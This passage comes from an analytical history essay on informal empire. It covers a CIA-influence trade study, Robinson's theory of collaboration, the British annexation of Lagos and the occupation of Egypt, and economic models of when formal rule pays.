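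The measure of influence comes from histories of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), many based on declassified documents. A country scores one in any year between 1947 and 1989 when its leader had come to power with the CIA's help or was receiving its covert support, and zero otherwise. Chile scores one from 1964 to 1970 under Eduardo Frei, zero in 1971 and 1972 under Salvador Allende, and one again from 1973 to 1988 under Augusto Pinochet. Angola scores zero throughout because the rebels the CIA backed never took power. Of the 166 countries in the sample, 51 had at least one year scored as one.

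The researchers then estimated an equation based on the gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the costs of trading, such as distance. In simplified form it is:

ln(imports from the US ÷ GDP) = country effect + year effect + β × influence + controls

The country effect removes anything permanent about a country, such as its location, and the year effect removes anything that touched all countries at once. β is then the average difference between a country's years under influence and its other years. The estimate was 0.293, which Berger and colleagues read as a rise of about 29 per cent in imports from the United States, though a difference of 0.293 in logarithms is strictly a rise of 34 per cent. Total imports did not change, so American goods were replacing other countries' goods. They found no statistically significant rise in exports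 to the United States.

The most persuasive part of the work tests innocent reasons why a friendlier government might buy more American goods. The increase was largest in industries where American firms were least competitive, whereas greater openness between the two countries should have led America to sell more of what it was best at making. The new leaders generally did not buy more from Western Europe, which they should have done if they just preferred the West. American aid and loans did increase, but could account for at most 16 per cent of the effect.

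Government purchasing seems to have been the main channel. The estimated effect was roughly zero for a hypothetical country with no government spending, about 0.10 where that spending made up 7.7 per cent of the economy, and 0.37 where it made up 27.7 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the interventions changed tariffs or increased American investment.

The estimate is less secure than it first appears. When Berger and colleagues compared each year only with the one before, it fell to 0.085 and was no longer statistically significant. They expected this method to give a lower figure because it relies on the years when an intervention began or ended, and the CIA was active for only part of those years. Their year-by-year estimates give this explanation some support, since imports rose clearly only in the first full year after the CIA installed a leader. The CIA also did not choose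 its targets at random, and although controlling for earlier trends in trade changed the result little, it cannot rule out every hidden difference between the years. The estimate is an average of effects that were larger in the 1950s and smaller in the 1970s and in Africa.

This finding also does not establish control in the sense used here. The statistics show that political influence changed what governments bought, but not what happened to leaders who refused. A leader might buy uncompetitive American goods because Washington could remove him, or because he was grateful and hoped for more help.

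### A working criterion

A dominant power informally controls a policy when the host government cannot change it against the dominant power's wishes without suffering a penalty it cannot bear, and when this remains true after a change of government. The penalty may be a blockade, a closed market or the loss of a throne, but somebody must be able to decide to impose it. If the host government can refuse and bear the penalty, or can find another customer or protector, it is under ordinary influence.

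To tell control from influence, a historian has to choose a particular policy and find an occasion when the two sides wanted different things. The Boer republics wanted a port and Britain repeatedly kept them from getting one, so Britain controlled their access to the sea. Argentina kept control of its rivers in 1849 and negotiated lower interest payments in 1893, and its trade policy came close to being under British control only in the 1930s. Where the two sides never openly disagreed, the best substitute is the kind of comparison that Berger and colleagues made. If neither a government's own interests nor ordinary trade would explain the choices it keeps making, it is probably not free to make others.

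Informal empire requires control of more than one important policy, such as tariffs, public debt, defence or the choice of ruler. A country can lose control of one of these and keep the rest. In China, for example, foreigners ran the customs service for decades while the government that employed them remained legally sovereign.

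## How does a bargain between an empire and its collaborators work?

A government under informal control still has to carry out the policies it concedes. After the Ottoman sultan agreed to low tariffs in 1838, Ottoman officials had to collect the duties and keep order in the ports. Colonial governments also depended on local people, since a few hundred foreigners could not tax or police millions by themselves. Robinson's 1972 essay, "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism", is about this dependence. He argued that collaboration explained both how "a handful of European pro-consuls" (quoted by Bührer and colleagues) had managed to manipulate the societies of Africa and Asia and how small nationalist elites had later persuaded them to leave.

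Robinson accepted that Europeans wanted markets and secure strategic positions, but he thought these motives could not produce an empire by themselves. If investment led to conquest, the scramble for territory should have taken place in the Americas, where Europeans sent most of their money and emigrants. Foreign capital and technology strengthened Japan and the Transvaal but weakened Egypt. Robinson attributed the difference to politics in the host society, and especially to whether Europeans could find people there who were willing and able to work with them.

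### Two bargains at once

In Robinson's theory, collaborators had to keep two bargains. In the first, they gave Europeans access, revenue or order in return for money, protection or office. In the second, they had to get their own society to go along with what they had promised, and their followers expected something in return. Robinson thought the second bargain was more important, because a ruler whom nobody obeys has nothing to offer a foreign power.

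The terms varied a great deal, as these examples from British expansion show.

| Collaborator | Gave the British | Got from the British | Needed from their own society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nizam of Hyderabad, about 1800 | Land to pay for a British force, and control of his foreign relations | Troops to use against his Indian enemies | The loyalty of nobles, who expected offices and income |
| A landlord in Bengal after 1793 | A fixed sum in land tax each year | Hereditary ownership, and any rent he collected above the tax | Rent from peasants, and agents to collect it |
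| An emir in Northern Nigeria after 1903 | Taxes, courts and local order | A regular income, and support against rivals | Acceptance by Muslim scholars and officials, who expected him to uphold Islamic law |
| A politician in self-governing New South Wales | Secure conditions for British trade and loans | Capital, a market and naval protection | Votes from people who wanted land and work |

A collaborator's bargains with the empire and with his own subjects limited each other. The British promised the Nigerian emirs that they would not interfere with Islam, and they kept Christian missionaries out of much of the region. This helped the emirs claim that Muslim government had survived the conquest, which made it easier for them to collect taxes for Britain. If the British had insisted on missions as well as taxes, they might have failed to get either.

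Europeans could put heavy pressure on collaborators, but they had to leave them enough to satisfy their followers. Robinson traced many annexations to a failure to do this. Europeans could also give a collaborator too much. A chief who controlled taxes, courts and appointments could use them to build a following, so colonial governments sometimes moved their patronage to a rival before the chief became too strong.

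Robinson's example of success was Japan, where the samurai reformers who took power in 1868 brought in Western technology and made the changes acceptable at home. He thought Chinese mandarins and Egyptian pashas had failed at this. But Japan is an awkward example for a theory of empire, because it stayed independent and soon acquired colonies itself. If its reformers were collaborators, so is almost any government that adapts to foreign trade. So collaboration alone doesn't prove that an empire exists. We also need to know whether the host government could have refused and survived the penalty.

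### Why a cheap empire needs more help

European governments could have afforded to run their colonies with many more of their own people, but they were rarely willing to pay for it. They raised most of the money and manpower locally, and only local elites could supply them on that scale. After the rebellion of 1857, for example, the army in India had roughly two Indian soldiers for every British one.

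The Indian Civil Service, which filled the senior posts in British India, had about 1,000 members around 1900, when India's population was a little under 300 million. That is one official for almost 300,000 people, although the population figure includes the princely states, which had their own administrations. Africa had more officials per head, but still very few. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, estimates that barely 3,000 European administrators governed nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies of the late 1930s, or about one for every 30,000.

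The phrase "thin white line" comes from Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian who had been a district officer in Nigeria. His figures for British tropical Africa in the same period come to about 1,200 administrators for some 43 million people. Nigeria had only about one for every 50,000 people.

These ratios make colonial rule look gentler than it was. They leave out the police, the technical departments and the army, which included around 70,000 British soldiers in India in 1900. A district officer could work alone partly because people knew troops would come if he called for them. The ratios are good evidence that the empire relied on local staff, but they don't show how willingly those people served.

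An empire that employs few officials usually has to let collaborators keep more power in return for their help. Richens argues that thin staffing forced colonial governments in Africa to work through chiefs and customary law whether or not they believed in indirect rule. Officials had some choice about how closely they supervised a chief, but it depended on the chief's standing. Crowder (1964), in *Indirect Rule*, describes the British officer as an adviser who was supposed to interfere only in extreme circumstances. In practice he interfered more often where chiefs governed small units or had doubtful authority, so weak collaborators took up more of an official's time.

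### The settler as collaborator

Robinson saw settlers in places such as Australia as the ideal collaborators because they needed very little persuasion. They had brought British law and business habits, sold wool and grain to Britain, and borrowed in London. Those who did well from this trade often ran colonial politics, so a commercial bargain with them was also a political one.

In much of Asia and Africa, Europeans had to deal with both merchants and rulers. The merchants profited from foreign trade but rarely controlled the countryside. The rulers who did control it owed their position to land, religion or descent, and might gain little from trade. A treaty that pleased the merchants could weaken the rulers. Britain did not face this problem with Australia's exporters.

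The description of settlers as ideal collaborators leaves out the people who already lived in the colonies and had not agreed to the bargain. New Zealand's settlers wanted Māori land, and the wars that followed were expensive for Britain, which at one point in the 1860s had more than 10,000 troops there. In Kenya and Southern Rhodesia settlers were a small minority, and London could not offer African leaders much land or political power without coming into conflict with the settlers. Settlers were ideal collaborators mainly where they had become the majority, which had usually harmed the earlier inhabitants.

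### How the choice of collaborators shaped colonial rule

Robinson argued that the choice of collaborators, more than anything else, determined how a colony was run. In his view, its land law, courts and constitution mostly made the government's alliances with these collaborators permanent.

Indian land policy supports him fairly well. In Bengal the British collected revenue through large landlords, but in much of southern and western India they dealt directly with cultivators. When they annexed Oudh in 1856, they took many villages away from the great landholders, or taluqdars, many of whom joined the rebellion the following year. Afterwards the British gave most of the taluqdars their estates back and made some of them magistrates, because they had decided they needed them as allies. These choices may have had lasting effects. Richens cites Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer, who found lower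 agricultural investment and productivity today in the areas where the British had relied on landlords.

In Africa the usual collaborator was a chief. Frederick Lugard, who had governed Nigeria, wrote in 1922 that people generally applauded the principle of ruling through chiefs but disagreed widely about how to apply it. Officials first had to find out who the chiefs were. A Sierra Leone report of 1935, which Richens quotes, told administrators to trace a people's history and institutions and then set up an authority that the people would "accept and obey now". The word "now" allowed officials to depart from tradition when it did not suit them.

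Africans also had good reasons to revise tradition, since claims to land and office now depended on it. One official in the Gold Coast complained that the manufacture of new traditions had become "a rural industry". The government could not easily stop this, because it had accepted custom as the basis of the chiefs' authority and was to some extent bound by it. Richens notes that this constraint hindered attempts to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land.

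Some societies had no chiefs to recruit. The American Historical Association's *England's Indirect Rule in Its African Colonies* notes that the British sometimes appointed a "chief" where there was no clear hierarchy. In south-eastern Nigeria they gave such men warrants to hold courts. These warrant chiefs had a bargain with the British but often no real one with their neighbours. In 1929 thousands of women attacked the courts and demanded that the chiefs go, and troops and police killed about fifty of the women.

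Alliances with chiefs tended to exclude the lawyers, teachers and clerks educated in colonial schools. A colonial report reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Indirect Rule in Theory and Practice* urged that "educated and other more progressive elements" should have places on local councils. It added that they might not get them because custom still decided who sat on most councils.

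In *How Africans Shaped British Colonial Institutions*, Bolt and Gardner compared the taxes that local African governments raised in Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Nyasaland and Kenya in 1948. These governments' capacity to tax differed a great deal even within one colony, partly because some areas were richer and partly because African elites had different relations with the colonial government. We would expect this variation if each district had its own bargain.

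Richens compared 33 African colonies and found that those with more administrators per head grew faster after independence. The relationship was strongest where political systems before colonial rule had been decentralised. He thinks having few administrators increased competition among Africans for land and power, which left the poorest people less secure. Although Richens tried to account for how governments assigned officials, they may have sent more to some colonies for reasons that also helped those colonies grow later.

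### The excentric theory

In his 1986 essay, "The Excentric Idea of Imperialism", Robinson placed the causes of empire in Europe's relations with Africa and Asia, whereas the 1972 essay could give the impression that they lay only in Africa and Asia. Bührer and colleagues quote his statement that imperialism's true metropolis lies "neither at the centre nor on the periphery, but in their changing relativities". Helmut Reifeld, a German historian, took him to mean that no single interpretation of imperialism deserves priority, and that historians should instead study how Europeans and non-Europeans worked together and how each side judged their unequal dealings.

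Robinson also compared these dealings to a market, in which each side had to concede more when it faced more competition, whether from rival powers or rival collaborators. In the 1790s the Nizam of Hyderabad had ties to the British but also kept a large force under French officers. In 1798 he agreed to dismiss the French-led force, which left the British as his only European source of troops. Two years later he ceded them territory to pay for their force. Competition among collaborators helped the foreign power, which could get better terms from a prince if his brother also wanted the throne.

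This improved on the 1972 essay by giving a reason why similar collaborators got different terms. But "changing relativities", like the six conditions of 1953, are easy to fit to a known outcome. To test the theory, a historian would have to identify each side's alternatives first and then check whether the terms changed as those alternatives disappeared. Hyderabad fits the theory, but it is only one case.

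### Guha and the politics of the people

Bührer and colleagues suggest that Robinson's thesis may have been something of a truism, though most earlier historians had ignored it. The more serious complaint is that he wrote almost entirely about elites. Indian historians felt this strongly because of the "Cambridge school", a group around Gallagher and his former student Anil Seal, who explained much of Indian nationalism as competition for office and patronage under British rule. Attard describes Subaltern Studies, a series of volumes that began in 1982, as partly a response to the Cambridge school's work. "Subaltern" means people of subordinate rank, such as peasants and labourers.

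Ranajit Guha, who founded the series, argued in its opening essay that ordinary Indians had a politics of their own. Elite politicians worked through councils and patrons, while peasants mobilised through kinship, territory and class. Deals between the British and Indian notables did not create or control peasant politics. In a book published the next year, Guha counted at least 110 peasant revolts between 1783 and 1900. So many revolts are difficult to explain by what landlords and lawyers wanted from the government.

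Robinson could reply that the second bargain exists because ordinary people may refuse to obey. He had also written that colonial rule met continuous resistance. But he treated the rest of society mainly as a constraint on its leaders and had little to say about what people wanted or how they organised. With his theory, we can predict that a landlord who demands too much from his tenants will become useless to the British. Explaining why tenants rebelled in one district but not in the next requires the kind of history that Guha wanted.

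Guha accepted that collaboration was real. In a later essay, "Dominance without Hegemony", he divided domination into coercion and persuasion, and subordination into collaboration and resistance. He complained that the Cambridge historians had written about collaboration but left out resistance. He also argued that coercion outweighed persuasion in colonial India, which directly challenges any account that treats bargaining as the foundation of empire.

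### Patrons, cooperation and force

Newbury's *Patrons, Clients, and Empire* explains how so few Europeans governed so many people for so long by looking to hierarchies that existed before the empires, and rejects "collaboration" as the explanation. A chief already had followers who served him in return for protection, and European officials could take a place at the top of this hierarchy without inventing a new one. This account fits early encounters well, when Europeans often arrived as clients of a local ruler and became his patrons only later. But the rulers Newbury describes also gained money and dynastic security by accepting European authority, so the account still includes much of Robinson's bargain under a different name.

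Bührer and colleagues use the broader term "cooperation" to include people whom Robinson's elite bargains left out, such as soldiers, interpreters, teachers and women. An interpreter might have no followers, but he could affect what a district officer believed about a village. Bührer and colleagues also insist that cooperation and coercion went together. Colonial governments usually turned to violence when cooperation failed, and they often used both at once on different classes. A chief, for example, might profit from an arrangement under which his subjects did forced labour. Bührer and colleagues accept that most local agents had some room for manoeuvre because the colonial state was weak, but they think even "forced cooperation" is too mild a term for slavery.

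Robinson accepted that cooperation might be voluntary or enforced, but he did not explore what this means for a bargain. A ruler compares the terms on offer with what will happen if he refuses, and the empire can make refusal worse by threatening to depose him. He may then accept terms that leave him much poorer than he was before the Europeans arrived. His acceptance shows that he preferred the bargain to being deposed, but not that he gained from the empire.

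The use of force also makes it harder to predict who will collaborate. In 1962 Robinson and Gallagher suggested that urban, commercial and bureaucratic states would be more tempted to come to terms with Europeans than simpler societies. The historian Terence Ranger replied that the African societies that resisted were not necessarily different in structure or motive from those that cooperated. The Sokoto Caliphate, to which most of the Nigerian emirs owed allegiance, had large towns, long-distance trade and a literate administration, but it fought the British in 1903. After the British took its capital, Lugard replaced the sultan, who had fled, with one who accepted British authority. The old sultan died fighting British troops four months later.

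## How do these bargains break down, and what can the dominant power do then?

When Lugard replaced the sultan of Sokoto, he had an army in the capital and an enemy who had fought him openly. Before a power with only informal control can choose a response, it has to work out what has gone wrong from less certain signs, such as a late interest payment, a closed trade road, or a ruler who agrees to everything and delivers less each year.

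### Five causes of breakdown

Collaborators often fail because the foreign power has asked for too much. A ruler who accepts low tariffs gives up money that paid his officials and soldiers. If he then has to suppress a profitable trade or give foreigners special courts, he offends more of the people who keep him in office. As he loses support at home, he needs more from abroad, which makes him look as if he serves the foreigners. Gallagher and Robinson describe something like this in China, where British pressure helped cause the strains that produced the Taiping Rebellion of the 1850s. Britain treated the Peking government's weakness as an embarrassment and tried to prop the government up.

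Debt has a similar but slower effect. A loan lets a ruler pay his supporters without taxing anyone, so the bargain may seem most secure while he is borrowing most. When the loans stop, he has to raise taxes or cut the army's pay. The people who bear the cost had no part in the agreement and may decide they have no obligation to uphold it.

In a revolt against foreign influence, the collaborator may still want to keep his promises but be unable to. Some of the rebels may want to take his place and be ready to honour most of his agreements once they have it.

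A rival power can upset a working bargain, because a collaborator with a second offer can ask the first power for more. The rival need not be European, and its offer may be partly a threat. In 1861 King Sodji of Porto Novo, a lagoon town west of Lagos, was sending his palm oil trade to the port of Whydah instead of Lagos because he was under pressure from Dahomey, the kingdom that held Whydah.

The fifth cause, the men on the spot, fits the theory least well because they may act even when the bargain has not failed. Henry Foote, the British consul at Lagos, attacked Porto Novo twice that year. Smith (1978), in *The Lagos Consulate 1851-1861*, explains that Foote used the seizure of one cargo of palm oil as his grounds for war, and that he chose a town he could reach by steamer without asking London for ships or permission. After the second attack, he estimated that 500 defenders and one man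 on his own side had died. Ministers praised him. They also depended on men like Foote for information, so a consul who wanted to intervene could usually supply evidence to justify it.

### Six possible responses

A dominant power whose bargain is failing can do any of the following, and often tries several in turn.

1. Ease its terms. This gives the collaborator a chance to recover his following, but merchants or creditors at home have to accept less.
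2. Replace the collaborator. This is quick and cheap if there is another claimant. The new man owes his position to foreigners, however, and his subjects know it.
3. Intervene and leave. Porto Novo signed a treaty soon after Foote's second attack, and its palm oil began to reach Lagos again. But the British left no force behind, and within two years France had declared a short-lived protectorate there.
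4. Share control with rivals. No rival can then take everything, but the partners have to agree on each step.
5. Withdraw. Britain restored self-government to the Transvaal in 1881, four years after annexing it, when the Boers had defeated British troops. Withdrawal is harder if another power is waiting to move in.
6. Annex. The dominant power becomes responsible for governing and defending the territory.

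"The Imperialism of Free Trade" (1953) treats annexation as a last resort, which is hard to reconcile with Robinson's later theory of collaboration. If nobody in a country will work with the foreign power, annexation leaves that power with nobody to govern through, and it might do better to withdraw. The loss of a collaborator is therefore not enough to explain an annexation.

Annexation makes sense if sovereignty would let the dominant power do something that influence did not. Sovereignty gives it a legal claim against rivals and lets it keep troops in a place without asking the local ruler. The dominant power can also set up its own courts and offices, which may attract collaborators who had little to gain from the old ruler, such as traders who want enforceable contracts. This reason for annexation is consistent with Robinson's theory.

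The theory does not specify the order in which a government will try its options, how many failures it will tolerate, or when an interest is too small to be worth keeping. Whether an informal arrangement fails also depends on what the dominant power demands. If it keeps adding to its demands, it will eventually find any such arrangement inadequate.

### Lagos, 1851–1861

Around 1850 Lagos, a small island kingdom on the coast of what is now Nigeria, was a notorious slave port. Its oba, or king, Kosoko, had driven out his uncle Akitoye in 1845. From exile Akitoye offered to give up the slave trade and admit the British if they would help him against Kosoko. He seems to have turned against the trade only recently. Smith found no evidence that Akitoye opposed it before he lost his throne, and a well-known slave dealer, Domingo Martinez, backed his attempts to recover the throne in 1846 and 1848.

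Kosoko had no bargain with Britain when, in February 1851, Lord Palmerston authorised the consul, John Beecroft, to offer Lagos a treaty against the slave trade. If Kosoko seemed likely to refuse, Beecroft was to remind him that he did not hold his authority "without a competitor". Kosoko refused, and at the end of the year the navy drove him out and restored his rival, Akitoye.

Britain could have relied on its naval patrols, but officials had come to accept that ships alone would not end the slave trade. Beecroft wanted Lagos under British protection, but ministers settled for replacing its ruler, probably because Akitoye had promised what they wanted and would pay for governing.

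Akitoye had little power as king. He died in 1853, and his son Dosunmu, whom British documents call Docemo, succeeded him with the consul's support. Kosoko settled farther along the lagoon at Epe with a large following and threatened both kings for several years. The monarchy was so weak that, in Smith's account, the consulate became the senior partner in governing the island almost at once. Replacing a collaborator usually creates this problem. Britain had found a ruler who would keep the bargain, but he needed British help to control his own subjects.

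The arrangement had not obviously failed by 1860. Lagos exported goods worth nearly a quarter of a million pounds in a year, and Dosunmu generally did as the consul wished. But the British now wanted more than they had in 1851. Consul Brand complained in April 1860 that Europeans could not recover their debts and that property had no effective protection. He proposed to occupy Lagos "either as a possession or by way of a Protectorate". Inland, war among the Yoruba states was closing the roads to trade, and Dahomey threatened Abeokuta, the Egba city in which British missionaries had placed their hopes.

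#### Debts and land

A. G. Hopkins made Brand's complaint about debt and property central to the explanation. In *Property Rights and Empire Building* (1980), he argued that changing property rights were both a cause and a consequence of the annexation. In much of the palm oil trade, merchants supplied imported goods on credit and were repaid later in oil. They wanted security for these advances, ideally land or a house, and a court that would order its seizure. But in Lagos the oba heard debt disputes, and a group of chiefs had rights over the land.

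Dosunmu could not easily give the merchants what they wanted, because enforcing foreign claims against his own people and letting creditors take their land would have damaged what support he had. British sovereignty offered the merchants a way to get these things without him. Hopkins notes that Dosunmu feared losing his jurisdiction over debt cases and did lose it after the annexation. The colonial government soon began to issue land grants, and by 1872 it had made 66 on the mainland alone, covering 104 acres.

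The new courts also had local supporters, including the Saro, people of Yoruba origin who had been freed from slavery and had come to Lagos from Sierra Leone, often with a mission education. Agoha (2025), in a review of Hopkins's later book *Capitalism in the Colonies*, describes their rise as business intermediaries and government employees, and the reorganisation of trade around property, credit and cash after the annexation. Britain had gained collaborators whom it could not have served as well under an oba. The change did not solve the original problem, though, because merchants still faced bad debts and weak sanctions against debtors.

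Hopkins's explanation fits the Niger Delta, east of Lagos, less well. Merchants there also traded on credit, and British consuls encouraged them to settle disputes with African traders in informal "courts of equity". Britain had no colony in the Delta and relied on consular influence until 1885. Lagos had a similar informal court, which Foote held at the consulate twice a week. So Britain could address debt to some extent without taking sovereignty. Smith attributes the difference partly to the Delta's small states, where it was easier to keep enough order for trade, and partly to the absence of French competition.

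#### Why Britain annexed Lagos in 1861

French competition seems to explain the timing. French officers visited Kosoko in 1859 and again in January 1861, and French firms wanted African labourers for French colonies. In February the foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, told the Colonial Office that Britain could not let Lagos return to the slave dealers or become a French labour depot. This ruled out withdrawal. Restoring Kosoko would have made little sense, since French officers had been visiting him. Foote suggested posting small detachments of black soldiers along the coast, but that would not have changed the government of Lagos.

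A protectorate was the obvious compromise. On 3 March Palmerston, now prime minister, suggested a treaty under which Dosunmu would accept British protection and promise not to give away territory without British consent. An official noted that they could propose this if the Colonial Office opposed taking possession. The Colonial Office was "very much averse" to new territory, but in June it agreed to taking possession. The choice between a protectorate and a colony depended on the Colonial Office's reply, which no theory of collaboration could have predicted.

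Historians have disagreed about whether ending the slave trade was a real motive. J. F. A. Ajayi and R. A. Austen called abolition "a mere pretext" for domination. The Atlantic trade was about to end, but Smith replies that nobody in London could have known this in early 1861. This persuades me that Palmerston was sincere, but it does not explain why a protectorate would not have been enough.

Foote had died of fever by the time the orders reached Lagos, and the acting consul was William McCoskry, a merchant who also held the contract to collect the customs. His instructions were to wait for further orders if he thought he would need force. McCoskry and a naval commander, Norman Bedingfeld, gave Dosunmu a few days and then told him that they would take the island on 6 August whatever he said. Dosunmu later protested to Queen Victoria that they had threatened to fire on the town. Bedingfeld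 admitted placing marines outside the palace, "near enough, if wanted".

Under the *Treaty with Lagos, 1861*, Dosunmu transferred the "full, and absolute dominion and sovereignty" of the island to the queen. He kept the title of king and could decide disputes between local people if they consented, subject to appeal to British law. In return he was to receive a pension equal to his net revenue. In July, before he signed, Britain and France had agreed that France could recruit labourers in India instead. Palmerston was still pleased with the annexation afterwards and did not mention the French, so rivalry with France may have hurried a decision he also wanted for other reasons.

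### Egypt, 1875–1882

Egypt was a self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire under a hereditary viceroy, the khedive. Ismail, who became khedive in 1863, borrowed in London and Paris for railways, canals, palaces and his army. The debt grew from about £3 million to about £90 million by 1876.

In November 1875 Ismail tried to raise money on his shares in the Suez Canal Company. The company was already under French management, and French financiers would probably have bought the shares if Britain had done nothing. Benjamin Disraeli, the British prime minister, bought them for £4 million. They made up about 44 per cent of the total, which did not give Britain control of the company. Guaranteeing Ismail's debts would have helped him more, but it would have put British taxpayers' money at risk, and ministers would only send an official to inspect his accounts. In April 1876 Ismail suspended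 payment on part of the debt.

#### Sharing control with France

Britain at first kept its distance from Egypt's debt crisis, and it could have left the bondholders to negotiate for themselves, as it later did in Argentina. But France wanted to act for its investors. Lord Salisbury, who became foreign secretary in 1878, later explained that Britain could give up its influence in Egypt, monopolise it or share it. Britain chose to share, he said, because giving it up would have put France across the route to India and a monopoly might have led to war.

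Britain and France therefore shared control, under an arrangement called the Dual Control. From November 1876 a British official supervised Egypt's revenue and a French one its spending. Well over half of the revenue went to creditors. In 1878 Ismail also had to accept a cabinet with a British finance minister and a French minister of public works. To save money, the cabinet put about 2,500 army officers on half pay, when the government already owed many of them back pay. In February 1879 a crowd of officers attacked the prime minister and the British minister in the street.

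In April Ismail saw an opportunity to dismiss the Europeans, and he appointed an Egyptian ministry and proposed his own plan for the debt, with lower interest. Britain and France could have eased their terms, but they no longer trusted him to keep any agreement. In May Germany protested on behalf of German creditors, which made delay look risky. Britain and France pressed Ismail to abdicate. When he refused, they persuaded the sultan, his legal superior, to depose him in June in favour of his son Tewfik.

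The creditors then gave Tewfik much of the relief they had refused his father, Ismail. An 1880 law cut the interest on the main debt to 4 per cent, although creditors still took about half the revenue. But Tewfik remained weak because everyone knew that Britain and France had removed Ismail. The Dual Control had also returned, and Tewfik could not dismiss its two controllers without British and French consent.

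#### The Urabi movement

Ahmad Urabi, a colonel from a village family, spoke for Egyptian officers against the Turkish-speaking elite that held most senior posts. In September 1881 he led troops to the palace of the khedive, Tewfik, and demanded a new ministry, a parliament and a larger army. Tewfik had no force to resist them and agreed to the new ministry and the parliament. Landowners and other notables supported the movement, and when the new parliament met, it claimed the right to vote on the part of the budget not pledged to the debt.

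Britain and France might have tried to work with the national party. Its programme, which *The Times* published in January 1882, accepted the debt and, for the time being, the foreign controllers. Gallagher and Robinson's description of the movement as a "pseudo-nationalist reaction" makes this option easy to miss. Cooperation might have failed, since Urabi depended on soldiers who wanted more money and there was little to spare in the budget, but Britain and France did not try it. The controllers believed that a chamber with power over half the budget would soon interfere with the other half. In January the two governments sent a joint note supporting Tewfik, which made him look more dependent on them and drove the deputies towards the officers.

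The British then considered asking the sultan to send troops, which would have been legal and cheap. France disliked the idea, partly because it had just occupied Tunisia and did not want Ottoman power to revive in North Africa. The sultan also delayed. In May Britain and France sent warships to Alexandria and demanded that Urabi, by then minister of war, leave the country. The ministry resigned, but within days the army and the public forced Tewfik to take Urabi back. The attempt to replace the collaborators by threat showed that Tewfik could not choose his own ministers.

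In June, riots in Alexandria killed about fifty Europeans and a larger number of Egyptians. Admiral Seymour, who commanded the British ships, reported that Urabi's men were strengthening the forts. With the cabinet's permission, he bombarded the forts on 11 July, after the French ships had left. The French parliament then refused to fund even a small force to guard the canal, so joint action was no longer possible.

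Ministers could still have withdrawn, but that would have left Urabi in charge of the canal and of a country that British guns had just attacked. According to Gallagher and Robinson, nearly all of Prime Minister William Gladstone's cabinet agreed that Britain had to intervene, though for different reasons. Historians still disagree about which reasons counted most. A British army landed in August and defeated Urabi at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September.

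The ministers intended to restore Tewfik's authority, keep Egypt under informal influence rather than annex it, and bring the army home. Gallagher and Robinson argue that the invasion made this impossible by crushing the structure of Egyptian rule. Urabi's army had been the strongest organised force in the country, and after Tewfik disbanded it soon after its defeat, he had only British troops to keep him in power. "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government," Gladstone remarked gloomily. Egypt nevertheless remained an Ottoman province in law, and Tewfik remained khedive.

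## When is formal rule worth more than it costs?

Gladstone's cabinet sent an army to Egypt hoping to avoid governing the country, then found it expensive to stay and risky to leave. Political scientists and economists have tried to analyze such decisions by comparing what a dominant power loses by working through an intermediary with what it would spend on ruling directly.

A government decides both whether to annex a territory, which changes who holds sovereignty, and whether to rule it directly, which changes who governs. A single calculation can obscure the difference. Britain annexed Basutoland in 1868 but left most of its government to chiefs, while British officials ran much of Egypt's administration for decades without British sovereignty. Most of the models are about who governs, so they explain annexation only where the dominant power needs sovereignty to govern.

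### Opportunism and governance costs

In *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, the political scientist David Lake (1996) starts from the idea that no agreement between states can cover everything. He arranges security relations along a line from alliances to empires, according to who has the rights of residual control, the right to decide whatever the agreement leaves open. A treaty might let a foreign navy use a harbour without specifying whether it can do so in a war that the host opposes. The host would decide this in an alliance, while the dominant power would decide it in an empire.

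In Lake's theory, a state choosing a point on this line has to consider two costs. One is the expected cost of opportunism, such as a partner taking the money and then closing the harbour. This cost falls as the dominant power gains more control. The other is governance costs, which rise with control because somebody has to administer and police the partner. If h is the degree of hierarchy, O the expected cost of opportunism and G the governance costs, the state wants to minimise:

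O(h) + G(h)

The dominant state should take more control until a further step would add as much to the burden of governing (G) as it would save in losses from opportunism (O). Full empire makes sense only if opportunism would be very damaging at every lower level of control, or if governing takes few resources.

Lake illustrates the theory with the early Cold War. The United States led an alliance in Western Europe, where most governments wanted American protection and had little reason to defect. The Soviet Union controlled who governed in Eastern Europe, where freely elected governments might well have changed sides. Expected opportunism seems a reasonable explanation for the difference. But the two costs are not independent, since Soviet control gave Eastern Europeans more reason to want to leave. They are also hard to observe in advance, so a historian who knows that an annexation happened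 can always infer that ministers expected opportunism.

Lake applied the theory to a century of American foreign policy in *Entangling Relations* (1999). In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he put more emphasis on what the weaker state gets, which is order and security in return for compliance. He measured American hierarchy by military bases, exchange-rate links and dependence on American trade. In a related article, Lake found that subordinate states spent significantly less of their national income on defence, and concluded that "subordination pays". The lower spending fits his account, but it could also occur if the dominant power discouraged its clients from arming. If subordinate states really do benefit, they should need less policing, which would make hierarchy cheaper to maintain.

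Lake's *Indirect Rule* (2024) focuses on the local faction that makes the bargain, adopting the policies the dominant state prefers in exchange for its support. Lake studies American relations with client states in the Caribbean and Central America, Western Europe and the Arab Middle East. These states kept their legal sovereignty, so what he calls indirect rule is mostly informal control in the sense used here. In a review, the political scientist Fordham points out that a faction can be expensive to keep in power and may draw its patron into unwanted conflicts. Lake also finds that such arrangements encourage anti-Americanism. The faction's opponents may then become more hostile to the patron, and replacing the faction with a popular government becomes riskier for the patron.

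Lake finds that indirect rule is more likely where a dominant state has large specific assets at risk and governance costs are low. A specific asset, such as a canal or a naval base, loses much of its value if its owner has to use it elsewhere. This finding helps explain why a great power backs a local faction in one country and leaves another country alone. It explains annexation less well, because the same conditions would also make direct rule more attractive.

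### Assets that are easy to seize

Some investments are much easier to protect with soldiers than others. In *International Investment and Colonial Control*, Frieden (1994) argued that colonial rule was more likely where the rents from an investment were easy to seize or protect and one power could protect them alone. Rents are the part of the profit above what the owner could earn by putting the money elsewhere.

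Frieden's argument implies that colonies should be more common where foreigners owned mines and plantations than where they owned bonds. The owners of a copper mine cannot move it, and a government that seizes it can go on selling copper, but a garrison can guard it. A factory that depends on its parent company for parts and customers is worth less to a government that seizes it, so its owners have less need of a garrison. A default on government loans often hurts lenders in several countries, and they can do more by jointly refusing new credit than one of them could by occupying the debtor.

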